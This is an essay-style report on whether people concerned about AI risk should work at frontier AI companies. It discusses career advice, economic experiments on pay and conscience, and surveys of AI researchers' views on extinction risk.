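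One argument against joining a frontier AI company's safety team is that these teams may already have too many of the field's best people. The field is so small that a team can take a large share of them and still be tiny beside the rest of the company. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The companies also have more applicants for safety teams than they can hire, so the next candidate for a given post may be nearly as good, while an outside group that loses a researcher may struggle to find another.

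**Employees can't speak freely.** Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated terms for what he could publish. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would treat a serious loss of this freedom as a strong reason to leave. The agreement deals well with formal censorship, but it can't do much about social pressure, such as the wish to avoid upsetting colleagues, which he acknowledges may restrict him too.

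**The job will change his views.** Carlsmith had already published many of his central opinions about AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with his colleagues. He declined to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues' views, since his colleagues might be right. If he becomes more optimistic, other people will be able to see the change by comparing his later views with his earlier writing, though they may not be able to tell whether evidence or working at the company changed his mind.

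Some people with experience in the field worry that working at a frontier AI company can make employees less concerned about risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one expert describes a worried person who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, and comes to think the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them before they joined. Another says that people at such companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) will be fairly easy. But this may instead be because optimists are more likely to apply and stay. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask the same people about their views before they joined and again some years later.

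Money may also influence judgement. Carlsmith planned to live so that he could leave comfortably even if Anthropic's shares lost their value. A critic still asked why someone in his role should accept shares at all.

**Joining endorses the company.** If someone known for worrying about AI risk takes the job, the public may trust the company more than it deserves. Carlsmith responded by publicly listing his disagreements with the company. He also admitted that his choice was a partial endorsement, since he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors. His explanation addresses the problem for people who read it, but many others will learn only that he joined. One reader thought Carlsmith had written a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion. Another replied that he just disagreed about how strong the objections were.

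### The advice from 80,000 Hours

Before writing its review of these jobs, 80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. It published the 11 answers it received as *Anonymous advice*. It chose the experts for their knowledge and variety of views, so the answers show the range of informed opinion but not how common each view is.

One expert considered it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or to do anything that draws more companies into the field, but would allow a job at a firm that keeps its research private and stays behind the frontier. Another thought that people concerned about AI worry too much about speeding it up, because one engineer's effect is usually small and easily outweighed by the benefits. A third objected to work on the main obstacles to general AI, such as making large models cheaper to train, but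 told students not to worry about their projects. A fourth would accept a capabilities job for someone who improved trust between the leading companies. A drop of one percentage point in one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it would be enough, this expert suggested, though it is hard to see how an employee could measure that.

When 80,000 Hours revised its 2023 review in August 2024, it strengthened the warnings and lengthened the list of jobs to avoid.

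| Subject | June 2023 | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that advance capabilities | Probably harmful overall, but many junior ones are harmless or even useful | Avoid work that mainly speeds up progress, as a rule of thumb with exceptions |
| Technical jobs to avoid | Work that makes very large models more efficient to train | Research and engineering aimed at more powerful models generally |
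| Other jobs to avoid | Marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | Those, plus business, product, design, communications, human resources, sales and operations |
| Companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all "seem reasonably inclined towards safety" | Specific concerns about OpenAI, and a preference for firms that acknowledge catastrophic risk |

80,000 Hours still favours technical safety research, some governance work, the design of company safety policies, and information security. It advises people who take such jobs to keep friends outside the company, watch for changes in their role, and stay financially and psychologically ready to quit. It has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk.

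Both versions make a large exception to the "avoid" list by letting readers take a job on it if they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. The people most likely to use this exception are those with the most favourable opinion of the company, and the unilateralist's curse gives them a particular reason to doubt that opinion. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This connection is relevant to judging the advice, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

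In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board stopped advertising mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its manager wrote in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that recent progress had created an "all-hands-on-deck situation" for AI. The change directs experienced people towards AI-related work in general, and the older warnings about particular jobs at frontier companies still apply.

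### The case for always refusing

In a post addressed to software engineers, one forum writer reports always answering "no" when they ask whether to work at a frontier company. The writer considers joining capabilities research there to be, by default, one of the worst mistakes a person can make, because the companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer and none of them is on course to control such machines.

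On this view, refusing to do capabilities work oneself doesn't solve the problem, because most safety work at the companies either helps them build larger models or gives them an excuse to. For instance, human feedback made chatbots easier to sell, and engineers can use a test for a dangerous ability as a target for improving the next model. The case for joining in order to raise the alarm later is equally doubtful, on this view, because senior staff see the important information first, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and the right moment to act may never be clear. Most recruits don't need the training either, since anyone a frontier company would hire can probably do useful research elsewhere.

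One reader objected that a company can't align its systems unless it employs people who know how. The author replied that the capabilities staff could apply good safety research done outside, and that if Anthropic's own researchers advised it to stop, it would not be able to follow that advice for long. In a similar discussion, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a commenter asked whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety. That question is awkward for anyone who wants every safety researcher to leave, but an individual recruit has an easier one to answer, because the company will have a safety team whether or not they join.

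Another reader argued that if the companies have even a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. But that employee may also speed up the arrival of superintelligence, leaving less time to prepare. If each extra month of preparation would raise the chance of a safe outcome by one percentage point, an employee who brought superintelligence forward by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours, would cancel the whole gain. Nobody knows either number well, and a safety researcher could easily do either net good or net harm.

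### The cost of refusing

Slower progress also does harm if AI would have cured diseases or prevented other disasters. *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don’t AI Researchers Quit?* lists this among the reasons worried researchers give for not quitting. Some think the benefits outweigh even a risk of extinction, while others think AI will reduce the total risk of catastrophe by helping with other dangers. A few think building human-level AI would be worth it even if it caused human extinction.

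The first of these views depends on how much delaying advanced AI would reduce the chance of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion alive. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of everyone living. By this rough estimate, the delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction. One engineer's refusal to join would delay AI only slightly, but the deaths caused by the delay and the lives saved by it would shrink in the same proportion, so the comparison stays the same.

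Someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 0.1% should therefore want faster progress, provided AI would save so many people, but someone who puts it above 10% should accept a year's delay even if the delay removed only a twentieth of the risk. Carlsmith thinks a few years' delay would probably be better even for an entirely selfish person. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, and that the only viable defence of building superintelligence now is that someone else would otherwise build it.

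### What the two sides would have to agree on

People who think it is wrong in itself to take part in such a dangerous project will refuse whatever the facts are. For most others, the answer depends on disputed facts, starting with how much one employee speeds up AI development. An expert in *Anonymous advice* noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the total. Another said, in effect, that the average is misleading because a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress. Frontier companies try to hire those people, so the average probably understates what their recruits contribute.

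The two sides also disagree about how much extra time would help. One expert imagines a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study, or 10 years with it. If humanity could survive only five years after inventing such a system, researchers would need to start well beforehand, and faster progress would leave them less time to do so. But 80,000 Hours notes that a delay now could make later progress more abrupt, because computing power would keep growing in the meantime. Researchers would then have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe.

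The case for joining also depends on whether the safety methods that companies use will work on much stronger systems. In the replies to the post for software engineers, one participant expected successful alignment to look like ordinary machine-learning research, and thought this was probably the main source of the disagreement. If they are right about alignment, the companies are good places to work on it. But if present methods fail once a model is more capable than the people checking it, safety teams may mostly be making products more useful. Tests on successive models can give some evidence, but the most important test would involve a system that nobody has built yet.

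The case for joining also depends on how a company would behave when safety became expensive. Carlsmith believes Anthropic once made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier but later gave up this restraint. He thinks the original reluctance was genuine, though a critic could treat this history as evidence that competitive pressure eventually overrides such restraint. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. The case for working at a company would be considerably stronger if it gave up a profitable model after its own researchers warned against it.

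The last open question is how rival companies respond when careful people stay away. If they carry on at the same speed with less cautious staff, refusing to join mainly makes the industry more reckless. If a shortage of skilled people slows them down, or their reputation suffers enough that governments step in, refusing does more good than one applicant would think.

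## Experiments on pay, conscience and codes of ethics

Schneider and colleagues used Swiss wage records and two laboratory experiments to test their wage model's two predictions, the immorality premium and sorting. One of the experiments is also relevant to the idea of joining a harmful project to improve it from the inside.

### Pay in industries that people think immoral

The wage data came from the Swiss Labour Force Survey, a representative sample of workers, for 2010 to 2016. The researchers chose 20 industries before looking at any wages. They expected six of them, including weapons, tobacco and gambling, to be seen as immoral. They then asked 177 students to rate each industry on a scale from very moral to very immoral.

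The researchers' own choice of industries could have favoured their hypothesis, so they also asked research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis to pick 50 industries. Two further groups rated these industries.

| Who chose the industries | Who rated them | Extra pay per standard deviation of immorality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 177 students | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% |
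| Research assistants | 45 students | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% |
| Research assistants | 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% |

A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between an industry's rating and the average. For someone who would otherwise earn 100,000 francs a year, the extra pay is between 7,400 and 14,800 francs. These figures account for differences in age, experience, managerial duties and place of work, and in the size and sales of the industry. The lower estimates are probably safer because they come from the industries that the assistants chose.

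The wage records can't show that immorality causes the higher pay, since these industries may also differ in ways that no survey measures. They also can't show whether people in these industries care less about morality than others do. Schneider and colleagues therefore set up experimental labour markets in which the jobs differed only in what the worker had to do to other people.

### A market for dishonest advice

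In 2017 the researchers recruited 240 participants from the student pool of two Zurich universities. To test their conscience, the researchers first asked them what number they would report to another person for each possible roll of a die. Participants earned five francs (about five dollars) plus the number of francs they reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. If the other person believed a false report, that person earned nothing and a donation to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, shrank by the cost of one child's malaria treatment. The researchers classed the 66 people who lied only to their own advantage as having low moral concern, and the other 174 as having high concern.

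Participants then worked in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for six computerised firms. In each round they could stay out or name the wage they wanted. The job was to advise a "client" on which of ten options to choose. The researchers recruited the clients later on campus. Nine options earned the client a franc and paid for one malaria treatment, while the tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away.

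In 12 markets, the workers had to recommend one of the good options. This made little difference, because a client who guessed would probably have picked a good one anyway. In the other 28 markets, they had to recommend the bad one in writing and claim that it "will save the highest number of children". Clients followed the advice 84% of the time.

Almost nobody turned down the honest job. When the job was dishonest, people with high moral concern asked for work in 62% of rounds and people with low concern in 91%. More than a fifth of the high-concern group never asked for dishonest work, compared with 4% of the low-concern group. As a result, low-concern participants had dishonest work in about 76% of rounds and high-concern participants in about 50%. When the job was honest, both groups had work in about 83% of rounds, so low-concern participants weren't simply keener to earn money.

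Pay for honest advice settled near 2.90 francs, and dishonest advice paid 2.58 francs more on average. The researchers charged workers 2.50 francs for the first piece of work in a round, to represent effort, so workers kept about 0.40 francs for honest advice and about 3 francs for dishonest advice. The gap grew over the 15 rounds, even though people who stayed out of the dishonest work could see their neighbours' earnings rise.

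These refusals also reduced the number of jobs filled. The honest markets approached six filled jobs a round, while the dishonest ones averaged fewer than four because some firms would not pay the higher wage. People who took the work gained from others' scruples, and they gained more in groups with more high-concern members.

Schneider and colleagues publicly registered this experiment in May 2020, three years after running it, so readers can't check whether they chose the analysis in advance. But they got similar results when they classified participants in other ways.

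Several days before the laboratory session, they had also asked the same students how willing they would be to work for 26 organisations well known in Switzerland, from UNICEF to the tobacco company Philip Morris. Students whom the die test later classed as low in moral concern were more willing than the rest to work for organisations that other people rated immoral, but the two groups hardly differed on neutral organisations. This links the die test to real employers, although the students only stated their willingness and did not have to commit to a job.

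### When refusing changes nothing

A participant who refused to give dishonest advice might have disliked giving it or wanted to save a malaria treatment. To separate these motives, Schneider and colleagues ran another experiment in 2023 with 354 participants, this time registering their hypotheses and analysis beforehand.

Six people competed for four jobs in each of 12 rounds. Computerised workers took any jobs that people refused, so all four were always filled. Anyone without one of these jobs moved a LEGO brick for a small fixed wage. In the harmful version of the job, workers had to choose the false statement that gun violence is an uncommon cause of death among American minors, which the researchers would then show to people in the United States. They also moved money from Everytown for Gun Safety to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against gun regulation. Only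 11.6% of participants thought it ethical to move money in that direction. In the beneficial version, workers chose the true statement and moved money the other way.

Workers had some control over how much good or harm they did. In the harmful job, they could transfer 0.60 francs, or pay 0.20 francs to transfer only 0.40. In the beneficial job, the same payment raised the transfer from 0.40 to 0.60. Computerised workers never paid. A person who cared only about the result had a good reason to take the harmful job, because if they refused, it would go to someone who might do more harm. The argument for joining a frontier AI company's safety team is similar.

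| | Harmful job | Beneficial job | Neutral job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which low-concern participants asked for the job | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Rounds in which high-concern participants asked for it | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| Average wage request, low concern | 1.13 francs | 0.76 francs | 1.13 francs |
| Average wage request, high concern | 1.98 francs | 0.81 francs | 1.28 francs |

In the harmful version, low-concern participants were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have the job in a given round. The harmful job also paid an average of 0.55 francs more than the beneficial one, and about 1.6 times as much in the last five rounds. One participant gave up substantial earnings by leaving the room rather than taking part, knowing that this would not change either group's donation.

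Schneider and colleagues conclude that people avoid such work mainly because they don't want to be involved in it. The evidence for that motive is good, but consequences may matter too. High-concern participants asked for the harmful job in four rounds out of five, compared with only three out of five in the malaria experiment, where staying out could prevent harm. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if some people refuse more readily when refusing can prevent harm.

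The beneficial job paid about the same as the neutral one, and high-concern participants were no more likely than others to get it. They gave up money to avoid doing harm but not, in this setting, to do good. This gives little support to employers that rely on their mission to keep salaries down, though moving a few tenths of a franc to a charity is a weak proxy for a career with a purpose.

### Reducing harm from inside

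Workers chose to pay to reduce the harm in 34% of harmful jobs, but to increase the benefit in only 17% of beneficial ones. The researchers had expected workers in the harmful jobs to pay less often, because the least scrupulous people would be doing those jobs.

Higher wages may explain part of this, since people with more money can more easily afford a good deed. When the researchers controlled for wages, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 10 and was no longer statistically significant. Some workers may also have wanted to ease their consciences after taking a job they disliked (moral cleansing), while those in the beneficial job may have felt they had already done enough (moral licensing). Schneider and colleagues offer these explanations cautiously, because they thought of them only after seeing the result.

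This is mildly encouraging for someone who hopes to do good from inside, because it means that taking a harmful job doesn't stop people from limiting the harm. But it compares people doing two different jobs, so it doesn't directly show whether a person should have joined or refused. Comparing the two kinds of worker is more useful for that question. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs together, high-concern workers made the costly choice 40% of the time and low-concern workers 16%.

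A full transfer in the harmful job changes the balance between the two groups by 1.20 francs, because one loses what the other gains, and a reduced transfer changes it by 0.80. If the rates of 40% and 16% hold for the harmful job, a high-concern worker does 1.04 francs of harm on average and a low-concern worker 1.14. Replacing a low-concern worker with a high-concern one would then cut the harm by about 8%. Even a worker who always paid to reduce the transfer would do two-thirds as much harm as one who never did.

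The experiment also gave conscientious workers advantages that a real employer may not offer. They had a guaranteed way to reduce harm at a known price, and no manager could overrule them. Their work could not help the employer grow, because the number of jobs was fixed. The result therefore supports taking a job that will exist anyway if the person who takes it will control something that matters. It gives little support for taking an ordinary engineering job in the hope of finding such an opportunity later.

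### Being one of many

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide the losses of the energy company Enron, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO", but added that this was no excuse. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when they think their refusal will change nothing.

They offered 124 people, mostly students in Bonn, a choice between ten euros and the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people faced the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and all eight would die if even one member took the money. In these groups 58.6% took it, an increase of 12.6 percentage points, and not a single mouse survived. (The animals were surplus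 laboratory stock that the laboratory would otherwise have gassed, as participants learned afterwards, so the experiment saved some lives.)

The difference was barely statistically significant, but Falk and colleagues found it again in an experiment with 481 people and a children's cancer charity. Participants could keep ten euros or give the charity 15. Of the 121 who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. Another 120 people were in groups of eight, where one member keeping the money was enough to cancel the group's entire 120-euro donation, and 58.3% of them kept it. When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the choice, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups and barely changed among people deciding alone.

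In both experiments, people who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were more likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the choice, so some people may have adopted them to excuse what they had done. But 87 observers with no stake in the outcome gave similar estimates, so self-deception is less likely to be the main explanation.

The remaining 240 participants in the charity experiment chose one after another and could see what earlier members of their group had done. Their position was closer to that of an engineer who knows that a company has already filled most of its jobs. Of the 153 people who decided after somebody else had destroyed the donation, only eight turned down the money. Among those at the front of the line, where no one had yet destroyed the donation, 43% took the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone. When they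 repeated the choice, after most of them had seen the donation lost, the share rose to 77%.

Conscience therefore seems weaker here than in the gun experiment, where many people refused even though refusing achieved nothing. This may be partly because the gun job required the worker to choose a lie and move the money personally. Pocketing ten euros after the donation is already gone requires no further act against anyone.

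In these experiments, one selfish member was enough to cause all the damage, whereas turning down a job at a large company can still shrink its staff. Given how often people took the money, a member of a charity group had only about a 0.2% chance of deciding the outcome, but most believed their chance was higher. If they had known the real chance, more would probably have been selfish. Persuading people that they are replaceable may therefore make them more replaceable, because it increases the number who are willing to step in.

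### Advertising a good cause

Employers can also appeal to conscience to attract workers. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a firm and advertised real jobs, telling some job seekers that the work served a social purpose. In data on more than 1,100 job seekers, mentioning the purpose increased the number of applicants by about 25%, roughly the effect of raising the wage by 36%. It also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately.

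For an employer, this is a cheap way to find good staff. It also makes refusal less effective, because more able people apply. A frontier AI company that describes its work as a safeguard for humanity may benefit in the same way, whether or not the description is accurate. However, the experiment involved a temporary job with an unknown firm, which is very different from AI research.

*Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports field experiments on two online labour markets, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Elance. Workers who received information about an employer's social responsibility asked for less money, and the best performers gave up the most. In the gun experiment, by contrast, doing good had no effect on wages. Burbano's workers learned about the employer as a whole, which may matter more to workers than the chance to influence a small donation.

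A noble purpose can also make staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the employer introduced a socially responsible message. Further tests pointed to moral licensing, in which people who feel they are doing good in one way allow themselves to cheat in another. The cheating harmed the employer, not the public, so this isn't direct evidence about safety. Still, a company can't assume that staff who joined for its mission will be more careful in everything they do.

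### Reading a code of ethics

Professional bodies hope that written principles will improve people's decisions on the job. In 2018, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The developers each had at least five years' experience.

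Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers had drawn the situations from developers' questions on an online forum and from an earlier study of business ethics. The topics included collecting users' data, being honest with customers and taking an employer's source code home.

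Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only while regulators were testing them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software to evade the test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. Among the students, the figures were five of 29 and seven of 34.

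The samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one option, compared with 50% of those who didn't, but even this gap wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The control group was also told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the code to that message. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

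Knowing about a real scandal may have mattered more. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the students had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of them had been willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not decide who knew the story, so the 19 students may already have been more interested in ethics. Teaching the case is still a promising idea for a course, and a lecturer could easily test it by describing the case to a randomly chosen half of a class.

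All of these answers concern what people would do after taking the job. A code might have more influence earlier, for example by giving an applicant a respectable reason to turn down an offer, but the experiment didn't test that. It also measured only what people said they would do. At Volkswagen, engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities.

### From students to AI researchers

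None of these experiments recruited AI researchers or observed people choosing between AI employers. The developers in McNamara's study have the closest profession, but they answered a questionnaire with no salary at stake and no job to refuse. The findings are better evidence of the direction in which pay and conscience affect people's choices than of how many people would refuse a particular offer.

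The most obvious difference is the size of the sums. A participant who gave dishonest advice in every round made roughly 45 francs from it. A researcher who turns down a job at two million dollars a year for one at 300,000 gives up 1.7 million every year, enough to buy a house or give a good deal to charity. Presumably many people who would refuse the 45 francs would accept the 1.7 million dollars. But the harm in the laboratory was also small. In the wage model, multiplying both the extra pay and a person's aversion to the harm by a million leaves the decision unchanged, but nobody knows whether aversion grows in proportion to the harm. It may level off while the harm keeps growing, in which case a large enough salary would persuade nearly everybody.

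The Swiss wage records cover real careers, so if moral reluctance does explain the premium of 7 to 15%, it persists at ordinary salaries and over years of work. But the records don't show what happens when one offer is several times as large as another.

A choice of employer is also far more public than a choice in the malaria experiment. Participants there saw one another's photographs, but the experimenters estimated a 95% chance that a participant knew nobody else in their market. An AI researcher's friends and former colleagues will know for years which employer the researcher chose. That should make researchers more reluctant to join a company those people despise, but it could have the opposite effect on a researcher whose friends already work there.

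Participants in the laboratory also knew from the instructions which option would deprive a child of a malaria treatment, and they could not argue that the bad advice might help children. At a frontier AI company the harm is uncertain and intelligent colleagues deny it, so applicants with strong consciences may differ mainly in what they believe about the work. A student who refused to give dishonest advice at any wage might happily join such a company if they believed its models would help cure malaria.

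## What AI researchers say in surveys

The experiments on pay and conscience had real money at stake but mostly involved students. Surveys question AI researchers themselves, but the researchers have nothing at stake when they answer. The two largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, only 3% of researchers named a threat to humanity's existence as their main worry about AI. In the other, half the researchers put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5% or more.

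### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe a survey their team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. They collected authors' names from 43,325 AI papers on a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these people. About 7.6% started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 complete responses, or 4.3% of the people invited.

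Of these respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector. Most had PhDs, and 81% were men. They came from at least 92 countries, although the survey was only in English.

The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted each answer by hand into up to three of about 50 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team defined as catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, made up 3.4%.

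The 3% figure depends partly on how the team divided the categories. Another 4.0% worried about alignment and control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, 1.6% about AI being unsafe in some unspecified way, and 1.0% about people losing their agency. Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of respondents, since one answer could count in several. Other categories also grow when combined, and nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So however the answers are grouped, only a minority worried about losing control of AI, but that minority was larger than 3%.

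Some researchers worried about the companies. About 4% named the concentration of power as a concern, 3% the pursuit of profit and 2% the conduct of large technology companies. Two-thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. Anyone who believes that can't easily excuse taking a harmful job by blaming the users, but respondents weren't asked whether they would turn down such a job.

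### Researchers and the public

Researchers were much more hopeful than the British public but feared many of the same things. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. When choosing harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

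The study compares researchers worldwide with the public of one country, but the team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere. The dates are a bigger problem, because public opinion may have changed since 2023. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

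Researchers were more divided about speed in 2024. When the UCL team asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, about 40% said no and 29% said yes, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) was inevitable were more likely to want speed. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable). The two attitudes may belong to different people, but either could lead someone to join a frontier AI company, whether to build the technology sooner or to make it safer.

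### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers about extinction since 2016. Its newest published survey, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), dates from October 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, offered them payment, and heard from 2,778, or about 15%. It repeated the survey in 2024, but in its *FAQ*, published in October 2025, it still promised those results "soon".

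Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave each respondent one of three versions of their main extinction question. The broadest asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked about the same outcome if people could not control advanced AI, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. For the broadest version, the median was 5%, but a minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

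Earlier editions of the survey had similar results. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, when 738 people took part, the median answers to three questions were 5%, 5% and 10%.

### Why the two surveys look so different

UCL's 3% is the share of respondents who named extinction, while AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability respondents gave it. If every researcher thought extinction had a 5% chance but worried more about fraud, AI Impacts would still report 5%, and the UCL team would find nobody who named extinction.

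An open question shows what comes to mind first, while asking for a probability can reveal beliefs people wouldn't mention unprompted. But it also collects numbers from people who have hardly considered the subject. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts cites this as evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the result. That seems right, but the answer also suggests that many respondents were making a quick guess.

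Critics object to how AI Impacts frames its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part. He complained that some questions told respondents to assume someone will eventually build machines better than people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part, later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others noted that the group had received money from funders who campaign on existential risk.

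AI Impacts has good answers to some concerns about bias in its survey. The invitation said only that the topic was "the future of AI progress", so most recipients would not have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people could have quit in protest. Half the respondents also saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

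It is harder to know what respondents mean by 5%. AI Impacts discusses an earlier study in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before giving their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. That is a fair reply, but it would still be unwise to base any important calculation on the 5%. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough and often inconsistent, and accepts that some respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction.

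The UCL survey had a lower response rate and offered no payment, and AI Impacts complains that the team doesn't report any attempt to reduce or measure the bias this may have caused. The survey asked each respondent for only one worry, so it doesn't show what else worried them. The answers are more than two years old, and researchers' worries may have changed since then.

The choice of sample can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that asked almost the same extinction question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the average among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

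Together, the two large surveys suggest that most AI researchers think a catastrophe is possible but few think about it much. This may partly explain why believing in serious danger keeps so few people out of the field. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% in a survey may never think of that number when comparing two job offers.

### What separates the worried from the unworried

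In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the causes of the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited through an AI safety fellowship.

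The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner.

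| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

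On average, all three groups agreed with the last statement, as did 77% of the whole sample. So even people who think the dangers are exaggerated often accept some professional duty to consider them. But the industry and safety columns each represent fewer than 20 people, so the smaller differences between groups may be due to chance.

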